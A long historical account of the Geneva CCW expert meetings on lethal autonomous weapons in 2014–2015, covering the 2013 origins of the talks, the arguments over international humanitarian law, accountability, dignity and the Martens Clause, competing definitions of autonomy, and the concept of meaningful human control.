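# The Geneva Expert Meetings on Lethal Autonomous Weapons, 2014–2016

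## How autonomous weapons reached the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 2012–2013

Diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) for weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Between 2014 and 2016, governments held three informal meetings about them at the United Nations in Geneva, the first under a French chair and the other two under a German one. In December 2016, they replaced the meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, and began without an agreed definition of the weapons. Most delegations thought of them as weapons of the future.

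Autonomous weapons first came before governments in the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, and the subject moved to the CCW within six months.

### The treaty and its rules

The CCW covers weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention itself is a set of general articles on joining, amending and meeting, and the rules on weapons are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols. Three came with the original treaty, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, on mines and booby traps, and on incendiary weapons. Governments added a fourth on blinding lasers in 1995 and a fifth on explosive remnants of war in 2003, so a ban on autonomous weapons would have been a sixth.

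Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* puts the number of states parties, or "high contracting parties", at 117 in November 2013. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal by objecting. It seldom needs to do so in public, since a chair will rarely put forward a text that he expects to fail. Subjects can therefore remain unresolved for a long time. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN observed in its 2013 statement that anti-vehicle mines had received renewed attention the year before, but that the underlying positions had not changed. However, any proposal that does pass has the support of the large military powers.

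The convention belongs to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and three IHL rules come up repeatedly in arguments about autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, so a soldier may shoot an enemy rifleman but not a farmer with a hoe. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, such as destroying a full apartment block to kill one sniper. Precaution requires attackers to check the target and take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as waiting to bomb a depot beside a school until the children have gone home.

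### Two reports and a campaign

Specialists had worried about autonomous weapons for some years. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked for an expert group on the subject, and his successor had to repeat the request. A wider public heard of the issue through *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, a 50-page report that Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published on 19 November 2012.

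Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that machines that choose and fire on their own targets would lack the human qualities that restrain the killing of civilians, whether through law or other means. It would also be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm, so the law would deter less. The two organisations wanted governments to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before anyone had them. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued a directive that set conditions and approval procedures for such weapons.

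The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed to win that ban, started in London on 23 April 2013 with a steering committee of nine non-governmental organisations. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign. Its members included a group of scientists and other academics called the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) and a British organisation called Article 36, named after the treaty article that obliges states to check the legality of new weapons.

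Alston's successor, the law professor Christof Heyns, had by then finished a report for the Human Rights Council. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) defined "lethal autonomous robotics" as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Heyns was more careful than the campaigners about what such machines could do. He wrote that they would not kill out of panic or revenge, and that they could hold fire until someone shot at them. They might comply with IHL in some settings, such as a traditional battlefield where the weapon only returns fire, but fail in others, such as when they had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. But he thought the question of whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill came first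 and might override all of this.

Whatever the answer, Heyns argued for acting early. He said people know too little about a technology's risks to regulate it well before it exists, but vested interests may stand in the way afterwards. Governments able to build these weapons said they had no plans to use them, which did not reassure Heyns. He pointed out that armies had at first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and had ruled out attacks with them.

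Heyns asked each state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons until governments had agreed an international framework. He asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a panel of experts from fields including robotics, military operations and philosophy, which would report within a year. He also wanted states to be more open about their national legal reviews of new weapons. Human Rights Watch had already called for a permanent ban, but Heyns left open what the framework would permit. He put the burden of proof on whoever wished to deploy the weapons.

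### The debate of 30 May 2013

Heyns presented the report in Geneva on 30 May, and governments had up to three minutes each to respond. Twenty responded, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013). Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) gives the number as 24, apparently based on a list of speakers that names Pakistan twice and includes the European Union.

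The best record of the discussion is a set of transcripts that Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the Campaign's coordinator, had made from the UN's video. All five permanent members of the Security Council spoke, and no state opposed further discussion (Wareham, 2013, *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’*). Pakistan wanted the international community to consider a ban, and Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium. Only the United Kingdom opposed a ban, arguing that existing law was sufficient.

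Much of the disagreement was about which forum should host the discussion. France favoured the CCW because it would bring together legal, technical and military expertise, along with the states whose participation would make any new rules universal. It doubted that a panel under the High Commissioner for Human Rights was needed. The United States thought the subject went beyond the Human Rights Council's core expertise. It wanted a forum centred on IHL that included states that had autonomous weapons or were considering them. The United Kingdom also wanted a body whose mandate covered new weapons, and the European Union suggested the UN's arms control forums.

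Wareham's later *Report on Activities* (2014) lists Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States as having called that day for the CCW to take up the issue. Her own transcripts confirm this only for Brazil and France. The British and American statements are consistent with choosing the CCW but do not name it. Pakistan cited one of the CCW's protocols as a model for a ban without proposing the CCW as the forum, and when it spoke for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, it looked forward to more debate in the Human Rights Council.

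The choice of the CCW over the Human Rights Council affected both the scope of the discussion and its possible results. Human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war and sets a stricter test for killing, so the Council's discussion would have covered police use of autonomous weapons and targeted killing far from any battlefield, both of which Heyns had raised. The Council votes by majority, so no single power could have kept the subject off its agenda, but its resolutions do not bind states. The CCW could produce a binding protocol, but only on weapons in armed conflict and only with the consent of every state that might want to build them.

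Political convenience probably played a part too. In the Council, autonomous weapons were discussed alongside drones. Cuba and Iran used most of their three minutes to condemn current killings by remote-controlled aircraft, and Iran named the United States. The American and British delegates both took care to explain that drones have human operators and are different from autonomous weapons. Both countries would have been more comfortable in a forum that discussed only future weapons. The United Kingdom also wanted no new law, so a body where it held a veto carried little risk.

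Brazil took a middle position. It suggested negotiating a future regime in the CCW, "without prejudice" to the Council's own assessment, and backed the panel that France thought unnecessary. Heyns made a similar case the following year, warning that a lasting solution would be less likely if either the disarmament or the human rights bodies handled the matter without the other (quoted in Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2014). When the Council discussed the issue again in June 2014, Brazil and Pakistan favoured keeping it involved, while Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred forums such as the CCW, according to the disarmament monitoring project Reaching Critical Will (2014).

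### Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

All sides argued from CCW precedent, and campaigners' favourite example was Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers. Sweden and Switzerland had warned of such weapons in the 1980s, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then gathered military, medical and legal experts to study them. The United States, which was developing its own laser weapons, accepted a ban only shortly before the CCW's review conference in Vienna. States adopted the protocol there in October 1995, before any army had used the weapon in the field. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*, calls the negotiations a notable exception among CCW talks because the parties reached consensus in only two years. Pakistan compared autonomous weapons to blinding lasers on 30 May 2013, and so did the UN's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, in a statement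 that a colleague read out.

The comparison with blinding lasers may hold only in part. A blinding laser is a device with one recognisable purpose, and an army that gives it up loses little. Autonomy, as Boulanin points out, is a function that engineers can build into many kinds of weapon, or into a network of them, for very different tasks. It also offers advantages that armed forces badly want. Heyns listed faster reactions than any human's and the ability to keep operating when the enemy has cut communications. It is also unclear whether a ban would come before the weapons were in use. The American delegate told the Council that the Aegis and Patriot missile defences, in service for decades, already met the basic definition in Heyns's report.

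The comparison still holds in one respect. Lasers are also a general technology, and Protocol IV prohibits those specifically designed to blind, but not rangefinders or target markers. States could similarly prohibit attacks that no human controls without prohibiting autonomy itself, and Heyns mentioned experts who thought that rules should address intent or use instead of the technology. Compliance would be harder to check, because an inspector can learn a good deal about a laser's purpose from its design, whereas the same missile might need a human's approval in one software version and not in the next.

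The other precedents were treaties that states negotiated outside the CCW after it failed to agree on bans. In 1996 its parties tightened the protocol on mines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. Canada invited willing states to write a separate treaty, which they signed in Ottawa in December 1997. Ten years later Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW had failed to agree to negotiate a ban, and that treaty opened for signature in Oslo in December 2008. Both processes avoided the veto and produced full prohibitions, but important states did not join. Boulanin and Grip observe in *Humanitarian arms control* that the cluster munitions treaty had 89 parties by early 2015, but all the main producers and users remained outside. This history helps explain France's remark about universality. It also gave the campaigners a reason to try the CCW first without depending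 on it.

### The mandate of November 2013

Support for discussing autonomous weapons in the CCW grew over the autumn. By Wareham's count, sixteen states backed the idea in October at the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York. France was about to chair the convention's annual meeting, and on 11 November its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Most of the states that spoke supported the proposal, including Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

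Gandenberger (2013) recorded the brief negotiation over the text in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*. India secured a phrase tying the talks to the objectives and purposes of the convention. Cuba wanted to delete the reference to emerging technologies, but Israel and the United States refused. China then proposed adding "existing" technologies alongside emerging ones, without success. The final wording kept the focus on future weapons and away from systems that armies already owned, which is the most likely reason for the dispute. ICRAC complained that the wording could discourage states from examining existing precursors. It also objected to the word "lethal", because autonomous machines with supposedly non-lethal arms can cause unnecessary suffering, and machines that attack only equipment could still set off a crisis if they reacted to one another in unexpected ways. Human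 Rights Watch (2013) was satisfied that the mandate was broad enough to cover all the main concerns, though it wanted other forums to act too.

The parties adopted the text by consensus on 15 November, less than six months after the first debate. A single objection would have blocked it, but none came, probably because the text committed the parties only to four days of talks, from 13 to 16 May 2014, with no power to negotiate and no stated goal. Simon-Michel would write the report "under his own responsibility", which, as Arms Control Today's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* (2013) explained, meant that the participants did not have to approve it. No delegation could block the report, and none would be bound by it. Simon-Michel called the meeting a first step and thought it too early to predict where the process would end. Human Rights Watch urged the parties to agree to start negotiations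 when they met again a year later. Negotiations, or even a second round of talks, would again require consensus in November 2014.

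## The 2014 meeting: law, responsibility and the morality of machine killing

Simon-Michel's meeting in May 2014 drew a record turnout for talks of its kind. UN staff counted 87 countries, and Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* gives the same number. Wareham also gives a figure of 86 (74 parties and signatories and 12 observers). Outside experts opened each session with talks on technology, ethics, law or military operations, and governments then asked questions and made statements. No government said it was developing fully autonomous weapons, and few had settled on a national policy. None of the 18 speaking slots on the expert panels went to a woman, which Norway and the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams criticised.

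### Arkin and Sharkey

The first day ended with a debate between two roboticists who had been arguing about armed robots for years. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology began with the poor record of human soldiers. His paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* lists reasons why soldiers commit war crimes, including revenge for heavy losses, bad training and pressure for a high body count. Like Heyns, he thought that a robot could take the risk of holding its fire and would not act out of fear or anger. It could also combine data from many sensors faster than a person, and it might avoid people's habit, under stress, of fitting new information to what they already believe. Arkin blames this habit for the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argued that if robots could obey the law better than soldiers, fewer civilians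 would die, and armies might have a duty to use them.

Arkin attached many conditions to this. He expected such robots to take a long time to develop and to work only in narrow situations, alongside human troops. His laboratory had tested a prototype in simulation. He told the delegates that nobody should deploy the weapons unless they could comply with IHL. He thought a ban premature but supported a moratorium until governments had agreed on definitions and researchers had found out whether the humanitarian benefits were real.

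Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, who chaired ICRAC, replied that decades of well-funded research had produced no reliable way for a machine to tell combatants from civilians. He thought proportionality was even harder for a machine to judge, because it requires an experienced commander's judgement and there is no quantitative way to balance military advantage against civilian lives. Sharkey added that computers are unreliable and open to interference, and that nobody can predict how an autonomous weapon will behave against an enemy who adapts to it. He also thought Arkin was imagining a single country using the weapons in limited circumstances, when in practice they would spread.

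Neither man thought that the machines of 2014 could obey the law, and neither wanted armies to deploy them. They differed in their forecasts and in the lessons they drew from soldiers' failings. The history of atrocities is good evidence that people behave badly in war, but not of how often a machine would kill the wrong person. Some of the causes Arkin gave for those failings would also remain if machines replaced soldiers. Pressure for a high body count, for example, comes from superiors, who would still give the orders. When a speaker noted later in the week that robots do not commit rape, Heather Roff of ICRAC made the related point that rape in war is often state policy.

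Sharkey's argument also has a gap, because human commanders have no formula for proportionality either, and Arkin's standard only requires a machine to do better than they do.

Some of the technical forecasts soon became outdated. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* reports that by the fifth year of the talks, the defence analyst Paul Scharre told delegates that machines could now recognise objects, which the experts of 2014 had not expected. But recognising a rifle is only part of distinction, because the law also depends on what the person holding it is doing.

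### Whether existing law is enough

On the second afternoon three legal scholars, Nils Melzer, Matthew Waxman and Marco Sassòli, told the delegates that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful and that existing law can govern them. Sassòli assumed that computers could one day distinguish civilians from combatants. Waxman warned that a pre-emptive ban could do moral harm, because the weapons might reduce mistakes and so spare civilians.

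This claim is narrow because, roughly speaking, a weapon is inherently unlawful only if no realistic use of it could comply with the law. A few lawful uses are enough to pass that test. The United Kingdom suggested one such use, in a place with no civilians and under a high level of human oversight. Israel described how an operator could create such conditions by restricting a system to certain territory, targets and tasks, and by programming it to stop and wait for a human when the situation was unclear. Israel wanted governments to judge systems case by case.

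The ICRC answered that the panel's case rested on "many assumptions and unknowns". It asked the speakers to clarify whether they meant that the weapons would be lawful in all circumstances or only in some. It was more concerned about predictability. In its opening-day statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), the ICRC had asked how anyone could test a weapon properly, or be sure that it would comply with the law, without being able to predict its effects. Sassòli himself called predictability imperative, and France asked him how predictable a weapon would have to be.

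Human Rights Watch wanted delegates to know that other lawyers disagreed with the panel. In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Docherty (2014) argued that where fighters mix with civilians, distinction depends on understanding people's intentions from cues such as tone of voice and body language, which humans can read because they can identify with another person. She also argued that the attacker must judge proportionality at the time of the attack, and that a commander's judgement when he deploys the robot comes too early. Suppose he launches a weapon at noon against tanks in an empty valley, and it finds them at three o'clock beside a column of refugees. The attack was proportionate when he launched it but may no longer be, and no human is there to reconsider it.

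Docherty replied that the weapons would not be confined to the narrow lawful uses. She argued that some armies have little regard for the law, and that others that generally comply might be tempted to misuse the weapons in desperate circumstances once they owned them. This is a serious argument for a ban, but in making it she largely concedes the panel's point about legality and shifts the dispute to policy. She does the same in her case for a new treaty, which she said would cover development and production as well as use, and would stigmatise the weapons even among states that did not join.

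Governments divided along similar lines. Pakistan called an autonomous weapon "a killing machine" rather than an ordinary weapon in human hands, and thought it highly debatable whether the same principles should apply. Sweden said that IHL effectively ruled out using such weapons at that stage, though technology might change this. Belarus said that if existing rules were always enough, governments could disband the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for negotiating arms treaties. China asked how anyone could judge the legality of weapons that did not yet exist.

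The panel chose to ask whether every possible use of autonomous weapons would be unlawful, and it had the stronger argument because nobody showed that this was so. But its answer gave governments little help with harder cases, such as cities and other places where civilians and combatants mix. Reporting on its own expert meeting that March, the ICRC said machines could not yet make the judgements international humanitarian law requires and were unlikely to be able to in the foreseeable future.

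### Who answers for an unlawful killing

The timing of the decision came up again the next day, when the legal session turned to responsibility. Thilo Marauhn of the University of Giessen argued that the decisive moment is the launch of the attack. He thought that responsibility depends on command and control and has little to do with the technology, and that a programmer, commander or civilian supervisor would not escape legal responsibility. ICRAC objected that this treats the launch as the final decision. It argued that an autonomous weapon chooses whom to attack after the launch, so control and responsibility pass gradually from the human to the machine.

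Several delegations shared that concern. Sierra Leone asked whether the designer, the developer or the country would be responsible for a malfunction, and Norway feared that nobody would. Campaigners call this the accountability gap. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a Harvard Law School clinic and released days before the second meeting, makes the fullest case that this gap exists. It concludes that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability under both criminal and civil law.

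The main difficulty in criminal law is intent. A commander who sends a robot to massacre a village is as guilty as if he had used a bomb, and the United States accepted that someone could use an autonomous system to commit a crime. But if he launches it in good faith against an enemy patrol and it kills farmers because it mistakes their tools for rifles, he did not intend the deaths and may have had no way to foresee them. Commanders can also be guilty of crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. That doctrine is hard to apply here, because a machine has no criminal intent and no court can punish it. A programmer who wrote part of the code years earlier is even less directly involved in the killing. The farmers' families could seek compensation under civil law, but they would probably have to sue a foreign army or manufacturer, often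 despite rules that protect armed forces from such suits, and then prove a fault in a very complicated system. Harvard Law School summarised the study as concluding that without accountability there is no deterrence of future crimes and no retribution for victims.

Boulanin and Grip report that in 2014 Sweden considered it beyond dispute that states are legally responsible for the weapons they use in war, however autonomous the weapon and however many people share in the decision. State responsibility closes part of the accountability gap, since a state can owe reparations even if no individual is guilty. But it does not provide the personal punishment that Human Rights Watch was concerned about, and victims usually depend on their own government to press the claim.

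Australia asked what happens to command responsibility when a present-day guided weapon behaves unexpectedly and misses. Such accidents often kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime. The accountability gap is therefore not entirely new, and its force as an objection to autonomous weapons depends on how often they would fail in ways that nobody could foresee. If such failures were common, Marauhn's focus on the launch might become more attractive, because governments could make it an offence to launch a weapon whose behaviour the commander cannot reasonably predict. That would give courts a human decision to judge, and it would also rule out many of the weapons that worried ICRAC.

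### Dignity

Campaigners value the argument from dignity because, unlike the arguments so far, it would not weaken if the machines became good enough. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and ICRAC's vice-chair, told the ethics session that the laws of war rest on recognising that the people about to die are human. He argued that taking a life requires someone to consider its value, which a machine cannot do. Heyns agreed, and Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* summarises his view that a machine's decision to attack, made without human deliberation, is inherently inhumane. On this account, a soldier wrongs his enemy by handing the decision to a machine, even if the enemy is a lawful target and would have died anyway.

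The Holy See, a party to the CCW, gave the most complete version of the argument. Its representative, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, said that even if programmers could make a weapon comply with distinction and proportionality, this would not be sufficient. In the text reproduced in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014), he argued that decisions over life and death call for compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable nor programmable". He cited studies that found soldiers have an innate aversion to killing, which sometimes leads them to show mercy in battle. Tomasi also worried that governments would find it politically easier to go to war if they risked no casualties of their own, and that smaller states and armed groups unable to develop such weapons could copy them.

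Israel and the Czech Republic thought the absence of human feeling could be an advantage. Israel argued that the weapons might comply with the law better than people because they would be more predictable and unemotional. The Czech delegation expected them to be efficient and to fail less often, which would reduce military losses and harm to bystanders. The United States asked how fewer civilian casualties would affect the ethical calculation. It also argued that machines match inputs to criteria set by humans rather than making decisions, so humans remain responsible for using them ethically.

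Both sides have a point, since a machine that lacks hatred also lacks pity, as Spain noted. The harder problem for Asaro and Heyns is that their principle would forbid much else. Artillery crews who shell a grid square and sailors who lay naval mines do not consider the value of each life they might take. Asaro could answer that a person at least thought about the attack and the people it might kill, but a commander who thinks carefully before launching an autonomous weapon at a particular enemy unit may have done the same. The dignity argument seems strongest against weapons that roam widely for a long time and select individual people. It is much weaker against a system that shoots down missiles. The Czech Republic made a similar distinction when it said it could agree to a ban on search-and-destroy missions with no human in the loop, but not to a ban on air defences.

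### The Martens Clause and public conscience

Opponents of the weapons also found a legal basis for their moral objections in the Martens Clause, a provision that dates from 1899 and appears in many treaties on the law of war. Where no specific rule applies, the clause keeps people under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. An article on the ICRC's blog (ICRC 2017) distinguishes a narrow reading, in which the clause only confirms that customary law still applies, from a broad one, in which humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law and can support a prohibition that no treaty mentions.

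Melzer, Waxman and the United States took the narrow view of the Martens Clause in Geneva. Melzer said the clause is not a binding rule and that public conscience is a valid consideration only in ethics. Brazil called it a "keystone" of IHL, and Heyns thought autonomous weapons were exactly the kind of case it was written for. The ICRC recalled that the International Court of Justice had called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology, and said that it represents customary law. This is a good answer to the claim that the clause has no legal force, but it does not settle the dispute, because a clause can be binding and still require only what custom already requires.

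Docherty argued that the weapons would fail both tests, because robots cannot feel compassion, which restrains killing, and because the idea of giving them power over life and death shocks many people's conscience. The evidence about public opinion was thin. At a lunchtime event, the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who was part of Article 36's delegation, presented a poll of 1,000 Americans in which 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons. Article 36 reports that people with links to the military, including veterans and their families, were more strongly opposed than the general public, which makes it harder to dismiss the opposition as ignorance of war. But 55 per cent is a modest majority in one country, and the respondents were judging weapons they knew mostly from description or fiction.

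The day before the meeting, Williams released a call for a ban signed by 20 Nobel peace laureates. Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons* records that on 13 November the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi International presented an interfaith appeal in Geneva, which urged governments to work towards a ban. These statements show that some respected people objected strongly, but they are weaker evidence of wider public opinion, since the signatories already supported the campaign's aim.

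Some participants also questioned whether such feelings would last. Canada thought that the "ugh factor" might differ between societies and fade as people became used to robots in civilian life. Germany noted that once-unacceptable technologies had become normal, though it did not want that to happen with autonomous weapons without proper thought. The United States warned that if public feeling could make a weapon illegal, the law would change with every shift in opinion, and said that people often denounce new weapons. Arkin cited Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139 as an example of how little a denunciation can achieve.

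The clause may matter more as a reason to write new law than as law that already forbids the weapons. Docherty said that concern about violating it did much to bring about the ban on blinding lasers, but governments still negotiated a protocol to establish that ban. If so, campaigners could succeed without winning the argument about whether the clause is binding, as long as enough governments shared their objection. Under the CCW's rules, that meant all of them.

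### A moratorium, and the chair's report

Austria made the most concrete proposal on the last day, asking states that were developing autonomous weapons to freeze their programmes and others not to start any. Boulanin and Grip say France and Spain rejected this proposal, but the statements they cite date from 13 May, three days before Austria spoke. The two countries were more likely responding to Heyns's call for a moratorium the previous year, or to Egypt, which also proposed one on the first day. Spain thought a moratorium premature until governments had agreed what it would cover. France objected that it would hamper civilian research, because the same technology has civilian and military uses.

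Others had similar worries about dual use. South Korea did not want restrictions on robots built for peaceful purposes, Japan mentioned the robots that had helped after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and the United States did not want to hold back rapid civilian progress. This objection is weaker against what Austria asked for than it would be against a halt to research on autonomy, where the software that guides a rescue robot through rubble could also guide an armed one. Fitting such software to a weapon and testing whether it can select targets is a separate stage of work. A government can stop its own army from doing that work without closing a civilian laboratory, though checking that other governments had stopped would be much harder.

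Simon-Michel circulated a four-page draft report on the final afternoon. It needed only small corrections, including the addition of the word "informal" to the title. According to Wareham, he listed four possible ways forward: exchanging information, developing best practices, a moratorium on research, and the pre-emptive ban that five states had requested. The wording of the third option is closer to what France feared than to what Austria had proposed. On responsibility, he noted that several delegations had asked whether the weapons would create an accountability gap. On ethics, he recorded both doubts that a machine could acquire moral judgement and the view that a commander or operator would still make the decision to use force. Many speakers thought meaningful human control could be a useful idea, and others wanted to study it further. Most delegations considered it too early to define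 the weapons or say where the talks would lead, and many wanted the talks to continue.

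## The 2015 meeting: defining autonomy and human control

In November 2014 the parties agreed by consensus to meet again. The second meeting ran in Geneva from 13 to 17 April 2015, and Michael Biontino, a German ambassador, chaired it. Wareham counted 90 countries at the meeting, slightly more than in 2014, while Morley (2015) gives 88 in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*. This time ten of the 30 outside speakers were women.

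The mandate still allowed only a discussion and a chair's report, but Biontino hoped to achieve more within it. He said he had proposed a "more policy-oriented discussion", according to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015). That was difficult while delegations disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was. Most had put off defining the term in 2014, although China had warned that talks without a definition would reach no meaningful conclusion.

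### Which weapons count

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, illustrates the disagreement. Because the crew may have only seconds to react to a missile, they can switch the gun to an automatic mode, in which it detects, tracks and fires at incoming objects unless someone stops it. Navies have used it for decades with little controversy.

France would have classed Phalanx as automated rather than autonomous because it follows fixed rules in a fairly simple environment. Boulanin explains that the French test was predictability. An automated system works in a structured setting and does what its operator expects, while an autonomous one can cope with open, changing surroundings, so its operator cannot always foresee what it will do. Germany also wanted to separate the two categories, and Boulanin suggests that the purpose was to keep existing systems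 out of the talks. But predictability depends on the place as well as the machine. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that a system can behave predictably at sea but unpredictably in a city. The same gun might therefore count as automated on a destroyer but autonomous beside a busy airport under the French test.

The United Kingdom defined autonomy much more narrowly. Its Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that an autonomous system must understand a situation as well as a human does, and that anything that merely follows rules is automated. Phalanx and every other weapon of the time fell far short of this standard. British delegates told the meeting that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist". They listed ten questions that targeting staff work through before approving a target, and said that even the technology then envisaged for the future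 could not answer them. Under this definition, Britain gave up very little by promising never to develop fully autonomous weapons.

Phalanx does count under the American definition in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 of November 2012. Like Heyns's definition, it depends on whether a weapon can select and engage targets by itself, and it includes weapons that an operator can override. This was awkward for the US government, which described the talks as about future technologies. Boulanin notes that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom presented its national definition to the meetings.

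The ICRC proposed assessing autonomy only in a weapon's "critical functions", which are acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets, rather than in the whole machine. A drone that navigates by itself but waits for a person to fire raises little concern under this approach. Phalanx is fixed to its ship, but it is included because it selects and attacks targets by itself. The ICRC was not asking anyone to scrap it. Such systems had caused limited concern because armies mostly used them defensively, against objects, in simple or predictable environments, and governments could learn from how people kept control of them.

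Two other approaches treated autonomy as a matter of degree. Sweden said that automation and autonomy lie on a continuum, so Phalanx in automatic mode would be further along it than the same gun with a sailor approving each burst. Marcel Dickow presented a scoring model from a research project that Germany had commissioned. It rated a weapon on physical factors such as time, space and energy, on its sensors and armament, on the human's ability to steer or veto it, and on machine factors such as fault tolerance and self-preservation. Phalanx would presumably score low for space and higher for independence from its operator. Such a score allows finer comparisons than a single label, but governments would still have to decide which score was too high.

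A treaty using the British definition would not have banned any weapon that an army owned. One using the American or ICRC definition would have needed an exception for missile defences, or many states with navies would have refused to join. The harder cases lay between these extremes, and UNIDIR mentioned the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area, and a type of sea mine that launches a torpedo. Both were already in service and attacked without a human approving the specific target.

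The two national definitions later diverged. The Pentagon reissued its directive in January 2023 and kept the definition almost word for word. The British government moved away from machine understanding as the test. In a 2022 policy annexed to a paper accompanying its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, it said that systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" were unacceptable. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed the acknowledgement that there is a line to draw but complained that the policy lacked detail.

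### Meaningful human control

Many delegations thought they could make more progress by discussing what people must do than what machines can do. They used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the NGO Article 36 had coined in a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with the ministry's 2011 doctrine, which described letting an aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and legal if the system could apply the rules of war. A human always sets some parameters for a mission, so a promise of human control rules out almost nothing unless someone specifies how much control is enough.

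Article 36 gave three requirements for human control. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, and the likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack. A commander who sees a column of tanks on a video feed and fires a missile that picks out one of them has probably met the requirements. If he sends the missile to patrol the district all day and hit any tanks it finds, he has not met them, because he knows nothing about the circumstances of the later attacks.

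UNIDIR gave the idea a wider audience with two papers in 2014, as part of a project that the Netherlands and Switzerland funded. The first framed the debate in general terms, and the second, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, examined meaningful human control. UNIDIR noted that people had begun to shorten "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control", which could mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. Some would argue that good design and reliable behaviour are enough control. UNIDIR also asked how anyone could keep control once an enemy had jammed communications, or when two advanced armies' machines were reacting to each other faster than people could follow. Armies have the most to gain from autonomy in such situations, so a rule that allowed exceptions there would achieve little.

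Before the 2015 meeting, Austria submitted a working paper on the concept (Reaching Critical Will, *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting*, 2015). In the opening debate, 18 delegations expressed interest in the concept, including Germany, Japan, Brazil, South Africa and the two countries that had paid for UNIDIR's work. (Wareham lists 19, but one of them, Greece, is missing from her own list of the debate's speakers.)

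The phrase had practical advantages for them. A diplomat with no technical training could understand it, and nobody had to predict what machines could do in 20 years. It also brought together objections that the 2014 meeting had treated separately, since a person in control can apply the law, answer for mistakes and consider the life at stake. Governments could support it without committing to a treaty. Poland, which was not among the 18, called it a useful framework "without any prejudice to the final result".

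France found the phrase "meaningful human control" "too vague" and preferred to discuss autonomy and predictability. India said its doubts had deepened since the previous year because the term's meaning, purpose and implications were still unclear. China warned supporters of the term not to assume that silent delegations agreed with them. Even Switzerland conceded that words such as "meaningful" and "appropriate" mean nothing until governments say what the control is for.

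The United States objected that people could read the phrase too loosely or too narrowly, and that it missed much of what humans do. It preferred the wording of its own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which covered judgement exercised while developing, acquiring and using a weapon. With the Harpy, for example, officials who tested it thoroughly and a commander who had good reason to think that only enemy targets were in the area might all have shown appropriate judgement. Article 36 would still want to know who had assessed the particular attack. The American wording therefore allows people to make the important decisions much earlier, which suits weapons that cannot communicate with their operators. It is also no more precise, since "appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "meaningful".

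Supporters answered the charge of vagueness in two ways. UNIDIR observed that the law of war already relies on terms that treaties leave undefined, such as "unnecessary suffering". Article 36 tried to make the idea more concrete. In *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), it told delegates that a commander's control shrinks as a weapon operates for longer, covers a wider area, relies on broader target indicators, or works among more people and objects that match them. An attack therefore has to be limited enough in space and time for the commander to judge it. This is a good answer because governments can write hours and square kilometres into a rule, although nobody at the meeting proposed the actual limits. It also explains why Phalanx, which fires for a few seconds over a small area of sea, worries people less than a weapon that searches for targets across a province.

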